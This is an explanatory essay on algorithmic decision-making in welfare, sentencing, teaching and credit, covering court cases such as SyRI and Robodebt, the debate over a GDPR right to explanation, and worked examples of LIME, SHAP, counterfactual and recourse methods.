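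Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system for identifying people at risk of committing fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check how the model worked, which facts it treated as signs of risk, or whether it singled out poorer and immigrant neighbourhoods. They also could not verify the government's claim that SyRI did not use self-learning software. The court left open whether SyRI fell under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The government did not appeal. SyRI was separate from the systems in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

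Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office held only annual totals. From 2015 the government divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, loses the job and claims benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits. The recipient then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

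Advocates soon worked out the averaging, but the public could not see how doubtful its legal basis was. In July 2023, the royal commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not permit debts calculated this way. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against averaging several times in 2017. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not learn of his rulings.

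In November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, the government conceded that an average could not prove a debt. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. Holmes's commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they automate decisions and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

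### Trade secrets, gaming and a human in charge

| System | Calculation | What outsiders could not see | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho home care | A constant plus a fixed sum for each answer | Formula, later the scoring booklet | Due process | Court struck down the formula |
| Arkansas home care | Rules that turn answers into hours | How the vendor coded illnesses | Notice to recipients and to the public | Courts stopped the algorithm |
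| Houston teachers | Statistical model of test scores | Code, equations and other teachers' data | Due process | Settlement, district gave up the scores |
| COMPAS | Weighted score from file and interview | Weights | Due process | Allowed with warnings |
| SyRI | Unknown | Model and indicators | Private life | Court struck down the law |
| Robodebt | Annual income divided by 26 | Legal advice and tribunal rulings | Social security law | Refunds and compensation |

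None of these outcomes was based on a right to an explanation, and machine learning was not the obstacle in any of the cases, except possibly SyRI. When Eppink questioned Idaho officials under oath about how an assessment became a dollar figure, each referred him to a colleague. The state could have published the spreadsheet at no expense, and doing so might have revealed sooner that no one understood it.

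A company does have an interest in keeping competitors away from its work. Smith's answer was that a public body which cannot give people a fair hearing with a secret algorithm should stop using it, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". Winmill found a milder remedy for a copyrighted booklet that Idaho's assessors used for scoring. The publisher feared lost sales, so he proposed showing people only the pages they needed, under a court order against copying them further. The Wisconsin court could have required something similar for COMPAS. (The EU's highest court took up the same conflict in a credit case in 2025.)

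The publisher also feared that people would learn to give the answers that scored best. This is plausible when the score depends on an interview with a relative about how well someone dresses or eats, but it is a poor reason to hide the weight of past arrests, which a defendant can't change. The Dutch government likewise argued that fraudsters would adapt if they knew SyRI's indicators. That might justify keeping the indicators from the public, but the government had not given the court enough information to check the system either.

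Deployers also argued that the software only advised a person who made the decision, but that person's role in these cases did not amount to meaningful human review. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The supreme court relied on this, although a judge defending a sentence he has already passed is not well placed to know whether it is true. Smith did not believe that a Houston hearing officer could freely ignore the score the district used to identify ineffective teachers. Idaho's hearing officers had no power to change a budget. In Arkansas, the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

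Brant Fries, a public health professor who helped design the kind of system Arkansas used, defended its complexity. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, arguing that a detailed formula shares out limited care better and that people would have to trust the experts. He had advised states to phase in changes and let staff adjust the results, and he thought Arkansas had been foolish to ignore him. His comparison works for the design of a formula, but Arkansas patients could not check their hours of care the way the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean. Someone still needs to check how the vendor programmed the formula, even if it is well designed.

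Lawsuits are an expensive way to do that. Eppink put the cost of testing Idaho's formula at about $50,000, and Winmill awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in interim fees. In May 2026, the National Health Law Program announced another such case against Nebraska over an algorithm that cuts home care.

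## The dispute over whether people are owed an explanation, 2016 to 2022

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has no article titled "right to explanation". It still seemed to let people find out how automated decisions about them were made by asking, which would be cheaper than a lawsuit. Lawyers argued for years over whether several of its provisions add up to a right to explanation, and philosophers argued over whether anyone should have such a right.

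### The wording of the GDPR

The GDPR kept the main idea of the 1995 Directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The table shows what the affected person receives under each of these exceptions, based on the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

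| Provision | When it applies | What the affected person gets | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the deployer collects data from the person | Notice that it makes automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and "envisaged consequences" for the person | Yes |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the deployer gets the data elsewhere, within a month at most | The same | Yes |
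| Article 15(1)(h) | Whenever the person asks | The same | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | When the decision rests on a contract or consent | At least human intervention, a chance to give their point of view, and a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | When any of the exceptions applies | The same as Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

A recital is a paragraph of the preamble. It helps courts interpret the articles but does not create duties, so nobody can directly enforce the only passage that mentions an explanation. The information duties in Articles 13 to 15 also refer to Article 22 and apply "at least" to the decisions it covers. A lender whose staff really assess each application may therefore owe applicants much less information.

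Suppose the invented lender refuses its applicant without anyone looking at the file. On a narrow reading of these provisions, it has done enough if its application form states that it computes a score from income, time in the job and missed payments, and that a low score can lead to a refusal. On a broad reading, it must also tell the applicant afterwards that two missed payments lowered the score by 120 points.

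### A right announced and denied

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of a decision. They were writing for computer scientists, and most of their paper is about discrimination. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. They argued that restricting only data that directly record these traits would achieve little, because a postcode can reveal much the same information, while restricting everything correlated with them could leave a lender with hardly any useful data.

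Goodman and Flaxman also argued that a lender could disadvantage a minority even if its data contained no prejudice. In their simulation, 95% of people repay their loans, whatever their race. A cautious lender approves applicants only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their chance of repayment is above 90%. With samples of 500 people, non-white applicants got no loans when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the lender had too few examples to be sure about them. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that people need to understand how such results arise. They thought an explanation should at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that someone could tell which inputs matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

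The legal argument took up only a few paragraphs. The first version relied on Recital 71, but a later one dropped the recital in favour of Articles 13 and 14, according to Selbst and Powles in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). By then newspapers and government bodies had repeated the claim.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected the right to an explanation in their 2017 paper *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Only a general explanation is possible before a decision, since there is no result yet to explain. They argued that the GDPR requires only general explanations, and called this a "right to be informed".

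Wachter and colleagues based much of their case on how the legislators drafted the text. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament wanted to add one to the binding article, and to extend that article to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. The Council, which represents the governments, suggested putting the right in a recital instead, and the final text did so. The researchers inferred that the legislators had deliberately left it without legal force. They also cited a 1989 judgment in which the EU's top court held that a recital can help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

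They argued that Articles 13 and 14 could not fill the gap, because deployers must send the notices those articles require around the time they collect the data, usually before any decision. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, since people can use it after a refusal. In response, they pointed to its word "envisaged", which refers to the future, and to the German version, which refers to "intended" consequences. They also noted that courts and legislatures had mostly read the similar right in the 1995 Directive as covering the general workings of a system. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the question and that a court might one day read an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

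The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22, which Parliament tried to amend. It is much weaker evidence about "meaningful information" in Article 15, because legislators can refuse to add a safeguard to one article without narrowing a right in another. Wachter and colleagues feared the regulation would be "toothless" and proposed ways to strengthen it, so they were not defending secrecy. Soon afterwards, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and another co-author, suggested avoiding the dispute by telling people what would have changed the result.

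### Replies from the text and the technology

Selbst and Powles thought both sides had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved." They argued that a person who receives such information receives an explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the affected person, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test it by what it enables that person to do, which should at least include contesting the decision and judging whether they have a claim for discrimination.

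They also disputed the distinction between general and specific explanations. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output, so anyone who has the whole model and a person's data can work out that person's result. The applicant to the invented lender needs only the formula, the threshold and three figures to calculate the score of 400 points and see that it leads to a refusal.

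This is correct about full disclosure, but neither side believed that the GDPR requires it. The practical question is what a deployer must add to a partial account. A bare list of inputs lets an applicant look for wrong data but doesn't show which inputs mattered. Selbst and Powles doubted that such a list is much of an explanation, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone contest a score. Selbst and Powles also did not want courts to prescribe a method, because a fixed duty, such as naming the principal factors, might rule out neural networks that engineers could usefully explain in another way. With this flexibility, a deployer can't be sure it has said enough until a court or regulator decides. American lenders have a clearer duty because they must give principal reasons.

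Selbst and Powles accepted that if a technology cannot meet the legal standard, deployers may not use it unless they change the technology or legislators change the law. They were also blunt about the title of the opposing paper, which they expected the defendant in the first court case to cite against a right that the paper partly recognised.

Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), preferred the word "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand a system's data and methods for themselves. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and wanted deployers to explain both how they had built a system and how they used it. They thought that a nominal human role should not exempt a decision from these rules, and that trade secrets should usually give way to data protection. The later *Legal and Technical Feasibility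 of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* also derives a right to explanation from several provisions taken together, and treats the secrecy of algorithms as a possible obstacle to exercising it.

Loredan writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) that a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation. For the regulation's first seven years, deployers had to rely on guidance from regulators.

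### The regulators' guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, published its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in draft in October 2017 and in final form in February 2018. The guidelines treat Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a deployer has to fit within one of the exceptions before it decides anything, whether or not the affected person complains. The alternative reading would let deployers carry on until someone objected.

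Companies disliked the prohibition. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the draft turned a simple right to opt out into a ban. The wording of Article 22 gives the critics some support, since it refers to a "right". The working party replied that Recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which would make little sense if they were lawful by default. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, found that five years after the draft, scholars had still not settled whether the article creates a ban or a right to opt out.

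Under the guidelines, a deployer cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply computed profiles without any real influence on the result. A human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Bygrave had read the 1995 Directive in a similar way, but the guidelines came from regulators who could impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

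The working party also listed areas where decisions could be serious enough to meet the threshold, including credit, health services, jobs and university admissions. In one hypothetical case, a card company lowers a customer's limit because of the behaviour of other people in the same area who use the same shops. Most targeted advertising would fall below the threshold, though repeatedly showing advertisements for expensive loans to someone in debt might not. The working party accepted that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist.

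Both camps could quote the guidelines on explanations. Supporters of a right could quote the authorities' statement that the information must be comprehensive enough for people "to understand the reasons for the decision". The authorities added that complexity is no excuse and that deployers cannot use trade secrets as a pretext for refusing all information. Their model answer to a rejected loan applicant gives the main characteristics the lender considered and the source and relevance of the data. Opponents could quote the passage on Article 15, which the authorities read as covering the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". Under that article, they wrote, the deployer should provide general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level".

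The difference between aggregate and individual weights hardly matters for a simple scorecard, where each missed payment counts for 60 points for every applicant. But in a model where the effect of one input depends on another, the average weight can be wrong for the person who asked. The authorities also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made", which is hard to reconcile with a right to aggregate figures alone.

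### An individual right as the wrong remedy

While others argued about whether the right existed, Edwards and Veale asked in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) whether it would do much good. They listed reasons a person might not get an explanation: a human took part in the decision, its effects were not serious enough, the deployer claimed trade secrecy, or the person never learned that software was involved. They also reviewed well-known algorithmic scandals and found that the GDPR would often have done little for the people affected.

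Edwards and Veale also saw a mismatch between data protection law, which gives rights to individuals, and the harm algorithms cause, which typically comes from how they classify groups. A true explanation of why one person was refused does not show how the algorithm treats a group. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that they have neither the time nor the means to use. They compared it with online consent, where people click "agree" without any real choice.

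Edwards and Veale would rather have regulators and civil-society organisations examine systems as a whole. The GDPR already contains some tools for this. For example, a deployer that bases serious decisions on extensive profiling must assess the risks in advance, and certification schemes could reward better design. In their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, they raised the possibility of moving from a right to an explanation to a "right to better decisions".

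The Idaho home-care case supports them. An explanation of one budget would not have shown that the state had built the formula on faulty records. Finding that out took lawyers and experts with access to the data. But those lawyers became involved because individuals noticed that their budgets had fallen and wanted to know why. Regulators have limited staff and no personal stake in a particular file, so individual requests can show them where to look. The two remedies compete for legislators' attention more than they conflict in principle.

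### Arguments for a moral right

Even a clear statute would not settle whether people ought to have this right. One argument for it is that an institution that makes serious decisions about people should treat them as persons who can understand and answer reasons. A refusal without reasons puts them in the position of a character in a Kafka novel. Selbst and Powles took this argument seriously but chose not to rely on it. They noted that it gives little idea of how much explanation is enough, and that a vague appeal to autonomy may not outweigh a company's concrete interest in a trade secret.

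A second argument, familiar from the American due-process cases, is that people need reasons in order to contest decisions. European public law makes the same connection. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes public authorities' duty to give reasons under EU law as a pillar of administrative law and a check on public power. To help someone contest a decision, an explanation must be detailed and accurate enough to reveal a mistake. This requirement creates a difficulty for the right's supporters. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, considers post-hoc explanations too unreliable for this purpose. If he is correct, the argument supports a duty to use interpretable models more than one to attach explanations to black boxes.

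The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh developed the fullest moral case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. This interest is especially important where institutions are hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid them, since almost everyone needs work, schooling and some form of credit. She argues that opaque decisions threaten this ability and that explanations protect it without placing more of a burden on institutions than they can bear.

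Self-advocacy is useful both before and after a decision. An applicant who knows the lender's rules can pay a bill on time instead of changing jobs, and one who knows how the lender applied them can object to a false entry. Vredenburgh therefore argues that people should learn both how an institution's rules led to the result in their case and what is supposed to justify those rules. Knowing the justification allows an applicant to go beyond contesting a single decision and argue that time in the job should not count at all.

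One objection is that people can have a representative advocate for them instead of advocating for themselves. In Houston, the teachers' union, working with a lawyer and an expert, achieved what no teacher could have achieved alone. An institution might therefore owe the representative detailed information and the person only a short summary. Vredenburgh's best answer is that most people never get a representative. Many participants in the Idaho programme had no guardian to help them, and few lawyers will take a case over a refused loan of a few thousand euros.

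### Arguments against it

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. They review psychological evidence that people often do not know what led them to a decision and give plausible reasons afterwards. Since institutions accept this from people, they think nobody should demand an account of a model's internal workings. Software should instead give the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of aims and considerations. Eric Loomis's case illustrates their point. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score, but neither he nor anyone else could check that claim.

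The comparison leaves out some differences. Applicants can question a loan officer, and the exchange may change the officer's mind. A biased officer affects only the applicants they handle, whereas a faulty weight in a widely used score affects everyone whose score it lowers. Investigators can also rerun a model with one input changed, which they cannot do with a person. If software can be examined more thoroughly than people, holding it to the lower human standard wastes that advantage. But the argument does work against anyone who would call it progress to replace a model with an unexplained human hunch.

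In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the bioethicist Alex John London (2019) argues that careful evidence of a medical system's accuracy and reliability can matter more than knowing how it produces its results. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that the action of lithium in bipolar disorder remains unclear. Medical theories that sounded convincing have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

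A pneumonia study is the best reply to London. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that the model was accurate, but a hospital that used its prediction to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. Researchers discovered the problem because they could read the rule. London can answer that a proper clinical trial, in which doctors act on the predictions, would also have exposed it. However, the trial would have exposed it later and with patients at risk.

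Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the duty to explain a decision should depend on how much harm the decision can do, not on whether a person or a program makes it. On his view, a refused borrower deserves reasons from a human lender too, and nobody is owed an explanation of a harmless program's decisions. This agrees with the American credit rules, which have never distinguished between decisions made by a scorecard and those made by an employee.

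The catch in his title is a more ambitious claim. Robbins argues that an explanation helps only if one already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that anyone who knows this could write them into ordinary software and would not need machine learning. The invented lender is a counterexample, because it may know that missed payments are an acceptable consideration and still need past data to learn that each one should take 60 points off a score. People can also recognise an unacceptable consideration, such as ethnic origin, without a complete list of the acceptable ones.

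*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) reaches the most sceptical conclusion. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to secure due process, to show that a human exercised judgement, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. It argues that the first three depend on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge who has to write an opinion may notice a weak argument and reconsider, but a program does not reconsider its decision when it prints an explanation. The program's explanation can therefore serve only to strengthen authority. If it is fluent, it may persuade people to accept a decision they should have contested, so a right to explanations could sometimes do more harm than good.

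The warning about persuasion is serious, especially for explanations that nobody can check. The rest of the argument leaves out the people who use the program. A lender that has to explain its refusals must decide which model to buy and whether it can defend the factors in it, and its staff can reconsider both decisions. Due process also depends on what the recipient does with the reasons. An applicant benefits from finding a stranger's missed payment in the file, whether or not the software reflected on its answer.

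### Who would receive what

| Position | What they would grant | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, on the GDPR as written | General information about how the system works | Affected people |
| Selbst and Powles | Enough information to exercise their legal rights | Affected people |
| Edwards and Veale | Examination of the whole system | Regulators and civil-society organisations |
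| Vredenburgh | The rules, their justification and how they applied to the case | People subject to institutions they cannot easily avoid |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Reasons of the kind a human official would give | Affected people |
| London | Evidence of accuracy and reliability for the intended use | Doctors, patients and those who approve medical systems |
| Robbins | Reasons for any decision that could do serious harm | Affected people, whoever decided |
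| *The Case Against Explainability* | No general right, because explanations can mislead | – |

London and Vredenburgh disagree less than they appear to, because they have different decisions in mind. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy or what later happens to the patient, but many decisions about benefits, sentencing or teaching have no such outcome to check against. For example, whether someone meets the legal conditions for home care depends on facts and rules, and the only way to show that the answer is right is to go through them.

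Credit falls in between, because a lender can count how many approved borrowers default but can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A scorecard could therefore have an excellent record among approved borrowers even if the lender was turning away reliable applicants because of errors in their files.

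## Methods for explaining a single decision, 2016 to 2019

Someone looking for an error in a loan file has to work out how the model reached a particular score. If the model is a short formula, this takes only arithmetic. Between 2016 and 2019, computer scientists published several methods for explaining individual scores from models that people cannot read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that banks, courts and hospitals should use readable models instead.

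The methods answer different questions and suit different people.

| Method | Question about the loan | Who is likely to ask | What the person running it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs matter most for applicants like this one? | Developers, staff checking a case | Permission to submit made-up applicants and see their scores |
| SHAP | How far did each input move this score from the average? | Lenders writing refusal letters, auditors | The same permission, and data on other applicants |
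| Counterfactual explanation | Which different inputs would have led to approval? | Affected people and their advisers | The same permission, or access to the model for a faster search |
| Recourse | What can this applicant do to get approved? | Affected people, regulators | The model's weights and a list of changes the person can make |
| Interpretable model | What is the whole calculation? | Anyone, including a court | The model itself |

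The invented lender's newer model is a better test of these methods than its original formula. It takes another 40 points off anyone who has both missed at least two payments and spent less than two years in their job, so the applicant scores 360 instead of 400.

### Fitting a simple model near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is complicated overall may still behave fairly simply among cases that resemble each other. LIME takes advantage of this in four steps:

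1. Make up many applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's inputs.
2. Run each of them through the model and record the score.
3. Give each one a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

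Here *f* is the black box, *z* is a made-up applicant and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is that applicant's weight, where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The first term measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near the real applicant. The second, Ω, penalises complexity, usually by limiting how many inputs *g* can use.

Four applicants are enough to show the calculation, though LIME normally uses thousands. They all earn 2,000 euros a month.

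| Years in the job | Missed payments | Score in the newer model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real applicant) | 2 | 360 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 460 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 420 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 480 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting formula adds about 87 points for one fewer missed payment and about 47 for another year in the job. It gives the real applicant 364 points, close to the true 360. If all four had the same weight, the formula would add 80 and 40 points instead, so the engineer's choice of σ affects the explanation. With the lender's original formula, LIME would recover the 60 and the 20 exactly, whatever the weights.

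LIME also works on text and photographs. It deletes words or greys out patches of a picture, then checks how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An accuracy test would not have revealed this, because the test messages had the same pattern.

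LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 made-up cases. Explaining one prediction by an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. LIME does not need access to the model's weights, so a court's expert could use it on a secret scoring system if the owner allowed several thousand queries. LIME can fail when the model's outputs vary erratically even among very similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well LIME's simple formula fits the made-up cases and showing users the result.

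### Sharing out the distance from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each input a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. The shares are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

Begin with an applicant about whom the lender knows nothing, and give that person the average score of 600. Then fill in the real applicant's figures one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. There are six possible orders for three inputs. An input's share is its average movement over all of them:

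φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and f(S) is the expected score when the lender knows only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

The order of the inputs doesn't matter in the lender's original formula if they are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the others. The shares are then −90 for missed payments, −60 for years in the job and −50 for monthly income, the same shortfalls the lender calculates for a refusal letter but with minus signs. They add up to −200, the change from 600 to 400. SHAP extends this calculation to models that don't assign separate points to each input.

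In the newer model, the order matters. The 40-point penalty applies only once both the missed payments and the short time in the job are in place, so whichever of them comes second takes the loss. In this version of the sum, the inputs that are still missing have the average applicant's values. (SHAP software usually averages over many real applicants instead.)

| Order of filling in | Income | Years in the job | Missed payments | Total |
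|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years before missed payments (three orders) | −50 | −60 | −130 | −240 |
| Missed payments before years (three orders) | −50 | −100 | −90 | −240 |
| Average, the SHAP value | −50 | −80 | −110 | −240 |

SHAP splits the 40 points evenly between the two inputs, so the lender doesn't have to choose between them arbitrarily, but the shares still don't show that the points depend on the combination of the two.

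Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only shares of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's actual output, which LIME's 364 points did not. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, its share must not fall. The proof does not determine whom to compare the applicant with. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed would produce different shares, just as it produced a different refusal letter.

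The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the number of input combinations doubles with every added input. Three inputs have 8 combinations, 20 have more than a million and 30 have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model.

Lundberg and Lee therefore offered an approximation called Kernel SHAP, which needs only queries. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to sampled combinations, but it weights them differently:

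weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

Here *s* is the number of inputs filled in and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. LIME gives the most weight to cases near the applicant, whereas the weights in this formula are largest for combinations with very few inputs filled in or nearly all of them. These weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A later version, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

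In practice the inputs are rarely independent. For example, people who have been in a job for longer tend to earn more. The share of the result that SHAP assigns to each input then depends partly on how the software handles such correlations, which has caused some of the disputes about SHAP's reliability.

### The nearest applicant who would have succeeded

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, but not from a share of −110 for missed payments. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000 if everything else about them had stayed the same.

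At the invented lender, using the original formula, any one of these changes would have reversed the refusal:

- one missed payment fewer, for a score of 460
- 500 euros more income a month, for a score of 450
- two and a half more years in the job, for a score of 450

The lender can give the applicant this list without disclosing its model's weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted deployers to provide counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, even when a human took part in the decision.

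Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it fits the data. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant, looking for the *x′* that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score is *y′*, here 450, and *d* is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The program keeps increasing λ, which raises the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough.

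The measure of distance decides which change counts as smallest. If the lender records income in thousands of euros, the pay rise is a change of 0.5 and looks smaller than removing one missed payment. If it records income in euros, the same rise is a change of 500. Wachter and her co-authors remove the effect of the units by dividing each change by how much the input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

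The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a typical applicant's distance from the median. Suppose it is 500 euros for income, two years for time in the job and 0.5 for the number of missed payments. The distances are then 1 for the pay rise, 1.25 for the extra years and 2 for the missed payment, so the pay rise is the nearest counterfactual.

A search for counterfactuals can return impossible values if it is not constrained. If it could use fractions, it would suggest 1.17 missed payments, which gives exactly 450 points. Wachter and her co-authors encountered this problem with a small neural network, with 941 weights, that they had trained to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test scores. The dataset recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first counterfactuals gave students values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers fixed this by running the search once for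 each permitted value. Some of the corrected counterfactuals showed that Black students would have had a better prediction if they were white, a clue that auditors can use when they look for bias.

The nearest counterfactual may also be the wrong one to report. If one of the missed payments on the applicant's record belongs to a stranger, the applicant needs to be told about that payment, and advice about a pay rise is useless. Wachter and her co-authors recommend giving several counterfactuals for this reason. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to another, and a distance formula cannot account for one applicant being about to get a promotion while another has just lost overtime.

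The original search used gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, so it needed access to the model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, list alternatives, including genetic algorithms that can search a model of any type. Every applicant needs a new search, which takes little computation for a small model but more as the number of queries and the time per query increase.

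### Changes a person can make

If both missed payments are genuine, the applicant cannot undo one of them. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes within a person's power. Their program looks for the set of changes *a* that

minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the changes possible for this person. Age can only increase, someone with a doctorate cannot lose it, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The cost function can reflect how unusual a change would be among the lender's customers. For example, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income can count as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

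The program repeats the search with different combinations of inputs and produces a list that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. They suggest adding one to American refusal letters. For the applicant it could look like this:

| Change | Now | Needed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €2,500 | 450 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 3.5 | 450 |
| Monthly income and years in the job | €2,000 and 1 | €2,300 and 2 | 450 |

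If no permitted change would alter the decision, the program can prove it. LIME and SHAP cannot do this, and an ordinary counterfactual search that finds nothing may have missed a solution. The program solved each problem in less than a tenth of a second. However, the proof requires the weights of a linear model. For other models, the suggested local linear approximation may find a useful change but cannot show that none exists.

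A regulator can run the same program on thousands of refused applicants to count how many have no way to be approved. Ustun and colleagues tried this on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, using several versions of a model with similar error rates. Some versions gave every customer a way to be approved, but others did not. The main obstacle was an input recording whether the customer had ever defaulted. The researchers proposed replacing it with one for recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against a customer.

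In another experiment, they trained a credit model without the 14,380 people under 35 in its training data. The typical young adult refused by this model had to change at least one input by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. An applicant could not have learned either result from a single refusal letter.

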